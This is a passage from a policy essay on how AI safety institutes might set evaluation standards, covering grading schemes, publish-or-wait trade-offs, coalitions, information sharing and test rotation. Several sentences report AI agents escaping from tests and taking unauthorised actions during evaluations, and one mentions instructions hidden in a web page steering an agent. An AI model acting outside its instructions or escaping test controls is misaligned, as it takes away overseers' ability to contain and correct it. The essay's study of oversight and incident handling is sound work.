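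| Grade | Rate of unsafe replies |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

A model that gives unsafe replies to 5% of prompts is graded "good" if the reference rate is 4%. If MLCommons later adopts a safer reference with a rate of 2%, the same model falls to "fair". The threshold can therefore get stricter as models improve, without a legislature amending anything. But a buyer who sees "good" on two certificates from different years may be looking at quite different levels of safety.

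AILuminate tests single replies to prompts, so it is of little use for assessing an agent that can break into a network. It overlaps more with Moonshot than with AISI's cyber ranges, but MLCommons, which develops AILuminate, has worked with Moonshot's developer, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, on tests in other languages.

The AI companies themselves may be the strongest rivals, because they have the models and run many of the tests. Two publications from their association, the Frontier Model Forum, cover evaluation practice, though neither is an attempt to fix a rival standard. *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how developers across the industry are starting to test for dangerous capabilities, and presents this as a snapshot because the science is changing quickly. An earlier brief, *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, called the measurement of AI safety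 "relatively immature".

That could change if governments delegated the job. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an independent industry standards body modelled on FINRA, as Сизов reports. FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. The AI body is still only a proposal, but it could make its tests compulsory for members, which CAISI cannot do. But it might easily adopt NIST's drafts to save time, and outsiders would have reason to distrust tests written by the companies being tested.

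### Are the British and American approaches converging?

In October 2026 AISI and the American agencies published separate documents on how developers should manage risks from frontier models. AISI's came out on 12 October. Four days later NIST's CAISI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which deals with AI agents that act outside their instructions during training or testing.

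The two documents have a good deal in common, although their separate publication within a week could look like the start of a split. Both are voluntary. UK AISI names CAISI as one of the technical authorities it has worked with, and hopes that the practices it develops will later inform formal standards. The American document advises developers to limit an agent's internet access to an approved list and to watch for unexpected activity, and AISI had just made similar changes to its own tests.

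This resemblance is weak evidence that either side copied the other. Both had seen agents escape from tests that summer, and the controls are common in cybersecurity. The American document marks individual practices with codes from the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, the source of much of its material. The Network's joint guidance from July is still the best evidence of convergence, because both countries endorsed the same text.

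The American definition of a "control incident" may be easier to trace. It covers only actions that nobody told the agent to take. If an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, its action counts as instructed, so the attack would not normally be a control incident. Another government could sensibly decide to include such attacks. If a British or German guide also excludes them, its definition probably came from the American one.

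## What should a safety institute do with an early lead?

An institute with an early lead should usually publish its protocol and software now, in a form it can revise, and be much slower to publish thresholds. This advice depends on how likely people are to keep using the first version after a better one exists, which nobody can measure in advance. The institute also has to choose its partners, decide what to keep secret, and consider whether writing standards is its job.

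### Publish now or wait?

An institute that waits has time to improve its text, but someone else may publish first. Few people argue for waiting in principle, though governments often withhold their methods. techUK (2024) reported in February that AISI would not disclose its detailed methods, because of the risk of manipulation. AISI released Inspect three months later. The White House has kept its testing framework secret.

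Suppose an institute is planning for the next ten years. It could publish a rough protocol today, worth 60 units a year to its users, or wait two years and publish a better one worth 100 units a year.

If it publishes now, users get 60 a year for two years, or 120 in all. Then the better text is ready. With probability p, users stay with the early text for good and get 60 a year for the other eight years. Otherwise they move to the better text and get 100 a year. The expected total is:

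120 + 480p + 800(1 − p) = 920 − 320p

If the institute waits, users get nothing for two years, and there is a 20% chance that by then a rival's text, worth only 50 a year, has replaced the institute's own. The average value after that is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90 a year, or 720 over eight years. Publishing now is therefore better if p is below 62.5%.

That limit moves a good deal with the other two guesses. Publishing now is better whenever p is below the figure in the table:

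| Yearly value of the early text | No chance of a rival | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 40 | 17% | 33% | 58% |
| 20 | 6% | 19% | 37.5% |

An institute has more reason to hurry if a rival is likely and its own early text would be good. But the example assumes that the rival's text is worse. If the two were equally good, users would lose nothing by the rival winning, and the limit in the top row would be 37.5% whatever the chance of a rival. An institute therefore has less reason to hurry if it only wants the world to have a good protocol than if it wants to write that protocol itself.

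The example may also overstate the value of waiting, because institutes improve their methods partly through user feedback. If the better text took three years without that feedback, waiting would yield only 630, and publishing would be better unless p was above about 91%.

The best choice can differ between parts of the same standard. Suppose p is 20% for a protocol and 80% for a threshold that legislators might copy into law. Publishing now is worth 856 for the protocol and 664 for the threshold, so the institute should release the protocol and hold back the threshold. These percentages are guesses, but thresholds written into law have so far been the hardest part of a standard to change.

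Calling a text a draft is only a partial safeguard, because others may build on it anyway. The Network based its guidance on an American draft that NIST could still have changed.

### Software or only guidance?

Written guidance takes little work to maintain and applies to any software, but two careful readers can carry it out differently. Shared software removes much of that variation, but it also spreads its default settings, including any bad ones. If 30 institutes use a package with a scoring error, all 30 scores will be wrong in the same way, and comparing them won't reveal the problem. But one correction to the package can reach every institute, whereas readers of a document may repeat its error until they notice the new edition.

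This favours releasing both the document and the software, if the institute can maintain the software. The document should explain the reason for each default so that testers know when to change it.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considered what the two institutes should share with the other members of the Network. Most cases depend on whether the information includes companies' secrets and whether a leak could help somebody build a more capable model or misuse an existing one.

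| Tier | Examples | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Evaluation standards, software such as Inspect, definitions of AI incidents, lessons about running an institute | Share by default |
| Grey area | Detailed test methods, unfinished research, forecasts, test results after a model's release | Decide case by case |
| High trust | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Keep from the Network for now, but perhaps share with a close ally |

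The advice for the top tier has held up well, since the members now share software and guidance. The grey area is harder because an institute abroad can't repeat a test without its detailed methods, but instructions for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities are also useful to a criminal.

Canada's institute has proposed sharing different levels of detail with different readers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian industry ministry (ISED), recommends telling the public how testers built and checked a dataset, perhaps with a few artificial examples. Trusted governments could see more, and the model's developer would get the detailed findings it needs to fix problems. This is better than choosing openness or secrecy for everyone, but it doesn't settle who counts as trusted.

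Thurnherr also mentions two drawbacks of sharing that are unrelated to leaks. Once several institutes have adopted a research plan, its author may find it harder to correct. Institutes that avoid all duplication may also end up with a "monoculture", in which nobody checks the common method by trying another.

### Fort's three coalitions

An institute that wants its method to become an international standard needs partners. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) scored three possible groups on responsiveness (how fast a group can write and revise a standard), legitimacy (whether enough countries and other interested parties take part for people to trust the result) and technical expertise.

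| Coalition | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: the 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, all of them rich democracies or the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| Model 2: the United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Model 3: the ISO/IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

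An institute could use all three for different subjects. Fort also expected an "AISI effect", in which other countries copy what the institutes agree on, especially if members make those agreements binding at home.

Events have partly supported Model 1. The Network is close to the group Fort had in mind, although Kenya joined and Germany and Italy did not. In July 2026 it completed joint guidance on testing, which Fort named as a suitable subject. But the members have not agreed on any safety thresholds, which were Fort's main example. Allies apparently find it much easier to agree on how to test a model than on which results are dangerous, even when they share many values.

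The Network has not been especially quick, either. It took 20 months from its first meeting to its first guidance, whereas ETSI took 11 months to turn Britain's AI security code into a European standard. The comparison is a little unfair because ETSI started from a finished British text. The Network needed only about six months once it had NIST's draft to build on. A good first draft may matter more for speed than the choice of forum.

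Model 2 has had a slower start. Fort hoped for progress before the Paris summit of February 2025. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways* (Curi, 2026). The subject is very close to the one Fort suggested, but these were politicians discussing a possible dialogue, whereas Fort had imagined the institutes negotiating standards with their Chinese counterparts.

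Fort's doubts about Model 3 still look justified. ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years, although a committee can start sooner. They also charge for most of their standards, a drawback for a small institute that could download AISI's software for free. A safety institute has no vote, so it must advise its national member or get one of its experts onto a working group. But the AI committee has a breadth of membership that no group of allies can offer. In August 2024 it had 39 participating members, including China and many countries that have no institute.

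The choice between formal bodies and the Network is partly a matter of timing. Fort suggested that institutes could agree on a standard among themselves and later submit it to ISO and IEC. UK AISI has described much the same plan for its work with AI developers, starting with best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". This approach seems right for definitions and statistical methods, but not for test items, which go out of date too quickly.

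ETSI is a useful middle option for a European institute, but its approval carries less weight in Asia or America. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends that Britain work through the network of safety institutes while staying as consistent as it can with both American and European standards, which will be difficult if the two diverge.

### Should China take part?

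*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that allies are best placed to cooperate deeply on AI, and that wider groups will have less common ground. Britain and Canada followed this pattern in October 2026, when they agreed to share information about risks, coordinate some evaluations and collaborate on technical standards (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). Allies can exchange sensitive test items that neither would show to a rival.

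A standard written without China may not apply to some of the world's most capable models. Chinese developers could ignore it, and other countries might regard it as a Western project. *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a narrower case for working with rivals. It proposes shared benchmarks for military AI, such as early warning systems for nuclear attack, where each side benefits if the other's system works. Even there, a government might hide a poor result.

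OpenAI has proposed an international body several times. In May 2026 it backed a US-led body that would include China (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog*, 2026). In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led forum that would make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules" (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026).

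The September version, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, gives the safety institutes a larger role. They would help develop standards through the US testing center and national industry bodies. The standards would cover how much AI research a company has automated, when a human must review that work, and how to classify and report incidents. The standards would not be licences or require approval before release, and each government would decide whether to put them into law (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*).

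OpenAI has an obvious interest in standards that don't restrict its releases. The proposal would also rely on an American center that has a small budget and has stopped publishing its assessments of models. Common severity levels for incidents are still a good idea, whoever leads the work. China and the United States could agree on what counts as a serious incident without showing each other their test questions. An institute could therefore develop test methods with allies first, but invite China to help define incidents from the start.

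### One method or mutual recognition?

A common method saves developers from repeating similar tests. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) warned against requiring a company to prove a product safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions. It compared a common method to a ruler on which each government could choose its own limit. Thurnherr adds that agreed methods would make it harder for developers to seek out the country with the weakest standards.

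Under mutual recognition, institutes could keep different methods and accept one another's results. This preserves some variety, which helps when nobody knows which method is best. Suppose three institutes use different tests, each with a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If the tests fail independently, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. If the institutes all use the same test, the chance stays at 30%. Kerry and colleagues similarly describe overlapping efforts in AI governance as natural experiments, some of which will fail.

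A government that accepts a foreign result needs some way to judge it. Institutes can't tell whether two scores agree unless the tests have something in common. The sensible compromise is for every institute to run a small common test along with tests of its own. The common test would show whether each institute can test competently, and the other tests might catch what the common one misses.

The Appia Foundation, a private body that OpenAI helped found, plans to turn international standards into practical criteria for assessing models, infrastructure and applications. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says the aim is to produce reusable evidence, so that institutions in different countries can trust each other's work. An institute could save effort by using such criteria, but it should first check who wrote them, since a developer would gain from criteria that its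 own models already meet.

### An assurance industry built around Inspect

AI assurance means testing AI systems and checking claims about them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to support a British assurance industry, partly because the institute can no longer count on early access to models.

Under the plan, the government would keep funding Inspect until it became the usual tool for public bodies, developers and private testers, which would lower the cost of starting a testing firm. AISI would help set requirements for testing AI in sensitive places such as critical infrastructure, where the government may want to hire British firms. The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) would then certify firms that met the requirements. Government contracts would give those firms their first work, and the certificate would help them find private customers.

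The possible rewards are large. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that British AI assurance has created 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. A 2025 government roadmap estimated that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. That growth would be extraordinary, and the government that made the estimate was promoting the industry.

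The plan would probably help Inspect spread, since every new firm would train staff on it and write tests for it. That would also make Inspect harder to leave, so if AISI then neglected the software, a whole industry would have to pay to switch. Foreign governments might also become warier. They have accepted Inspect as a free tool, but accepting a British certificate would mean trusting British decisions about who may test, and the c:cure scheme failed partly because it required that kind of trust.

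Another problem is that developers who pay for tests can choose the most lenient tester, as manufacturers could under the Common Criteria. Accreditation would catch incompetent testers more easily than lenient ones. AISI could repeat a random sample of the tests and publish how often its results differed, but this would take some of its best staff away from research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against overstretching those staff, and accept that the plan needs a political decision to widen AISI's remit.

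### Keeping an early standard correctable

In the publish-or-wait example, the institute can estimate the value of anything that makes the early text easier to replace. If good design cuts p from 70% to 40%, the expected value of publishing now rises from 696 to 792, which takes it from slightly worse than waiting to clearly better.

The easiest step is to number each version of a test and report that number with every score. Whenever the institute changes the test, it should run the old and new versions on the same models so that people can compare results. New versions are harder to manage once a law cites the test. If the law names a specific version, legislators have to amend it before a newer one can take its place. If the law accepts whichever version is current, a technical institute can change companies' legal duties without a vote. One solution is to let a regulator approve each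 new version after a short consultation.

An institute could state that it will stop recommending a version of a text after 12 months unless it renews the recommendation, which would force somebody to look at the text again. But an institute that loses its budget may let a useful text lapse with nothing to replace it, and the expiry date doesn't bind anyone who has copied the text. For example, the 10²⁶ threshold was temporary in the federal order, but the states copied the number without the time limit.

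An institute may do better to revise a test when a set condition is met than on a fixed date. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five AI companies' safety policies with international risk management standards. It finds the standards rigorous but slow to change, and recommends clear criteria for when a developer must update its risk management. For example, an institute could promise a new edition of a test when three developers' models score above 90%. It would then revise a test of simple questions often and leave a sound statistical method unchanged for years.

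Thresholds belong in a separate document from the protocol, so that foreign governments can adopt one without the other. Ziosi and colleagues also want whoever sets a threshold to justify it and connect it to the likelihood and severity of harm. A rule that applies when a model succeeds in 30% of simulated attacks should come with an estimate of the damage such a model could do. When better evidence arrives, people can change the threshold without changing the test. Separate documents are somewhat less simple to use, because a buyer who sees only a score has to look elsewhere to learn what it means.

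Test questions should stay private and change regularly. ISED wants institutes in the Network to hold some of these questions. It argues that they would have to withhold a large share, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. For example, an institute with 300 questions in three batches could publish the oldest batch each year and write a new one. Two-thirds of the questions would carry over, which would keep successive scores comparable, and outsiders could eventually inspect every question.

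The published batch can also help detect whether a model has trained on the test. If a model answers 90 of 100 published questions correctly but only 70 of 100 equally difficult private ones, it has probably trained on the published questions or close copies, because the 20-point gap is well beyond the margin of error of about 11 points. Rotation is much more expensive for complicated tests such as cyber ranges, though.

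The most valuable check on an AI test, and the hardest to arrange, is to compare its scores with evidence from outside the test. Drivers' fuel records exposed the faults in Europe's emissions test because they came from outside the laboratory. AI testers could use reports of real cyberattacks, or trials of how much a model helps people do a task. But a popular model will appear in more attacks because more people use it, and nobody can wait for a biological attack to find out whether a test was right. Agreed definitions of incidents would at least give institutes comparable records of smaller failures.

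AISI's own mishap suggests how fast an institute can act on such evidence. AISI reported its agents' unauthorised actions online in August 2026, and by 1 October it had tightened its controls and was able to resume most of its evaluations. A committee that needed agreement from dozens of countries would have taken far longer.

### Should institutes leave standards to others?

Some people would prefer safety institutes to concentrate on research. Standards bodies know how to run consultations and balance competing interests, whereas most institutes lack the staff and mandate for this. Setting standards could also damage the institutes' research. Developers share models and information with AISI voluntarily, and they may become less frank if its findings become rules they have to follow. Experts who attend committee meetings also have less time to find out what models can do.

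Fort accepts that institutes could limit themselves to research and advice, but thinks they could also act as standards bodies in the right circumstances. General standards bodies have much less expertise in AI, and Fort worries that companies will dominate the discussion if no public body knows enough to challenge them.

The objection is strongest for thresholds and certification. Deciding how much risk a country should accept is a political choice, and an institute that certifies models would come under pressure to defend its past decisions. The objection is much weaker for protocols. If an institute publishes good research on testing, people will copy its methods, whether or not it calls them a standard. If it ignores how they use those methods, it gives up the chance to correct mistakes. AISI has so far taken a reasonable middle position by offering its expertise without trying to impose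 requirements.

### Advice for three kinds of institute

A large early institute, such as AISI, should publish numbered versions of its protocols along with working software, and budget for years of maintenance. It should give foreign users a real say in changes to the software, because they will find it easier to stay with a package they help manage. CSIS argued in 2024 that members should earn leadership of the Network through their contributions, and maintaining a shared tool is a good way to do that. AISI should send stable material, such as definitions, to formal bodies through the British Standards Institution. It should also keep developing its methods on downloadable models, which no foreign government can ask a company to withhold.

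A small institute should choose a subject that larger ones have neglected and publish on it first. Singapore has done this with tests in many languages and the testing of whole AI systems. If an institute has ten technical staff and needs three of them to maintain its own general testing package, it uses almost a third of its capacity to duplicate something it could get free. It would do better to write new tests for an existing package. The French institute, as summarised by UK AISI, advises starting with the decision the test will inform and asking which results would change it. A quick, cheap test can then show whether a longer one is worthwhile.

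A small institute gains little by publishing the first threshold, since a different threshold in a larger market can easily displace it. But it should join international standards work early, while the scope is still undecided.

A latecomer, such as Germany's new institute, can start from the system described in AISI's Engineering Playbook, which took two years to build. It should keep its own questions and grading rules separate from the software so it can move them to other software later.

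The latecomer should also use some of the time it saves to check the methods it borrowed. It could run Inspect and a rival package on the same downloadable model, investigate every large difference between the scores, and publish what it finds. The early institutes have less reason to do this, because it might show that their own methods need replacing.
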